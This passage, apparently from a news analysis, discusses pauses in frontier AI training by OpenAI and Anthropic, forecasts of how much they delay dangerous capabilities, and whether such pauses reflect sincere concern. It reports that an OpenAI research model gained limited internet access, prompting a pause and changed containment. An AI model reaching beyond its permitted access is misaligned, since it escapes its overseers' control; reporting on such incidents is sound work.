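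OpenAI's pause two months earlier has a simpler explanation than copying Anthropic or trying to impress customers. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed after changing its containment.

The delay may also have been a small sacrifice for Anthropic. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research was continuing. A company could take a step that small out of sincere concern or to look concerned. Anthropic's motives will be easier to judge in January, when it plans to start training. If the security work is unfinished by then and rivals have released better models, waiting longer would be a much larger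 sacrifice, and fewer people would be paying attention.
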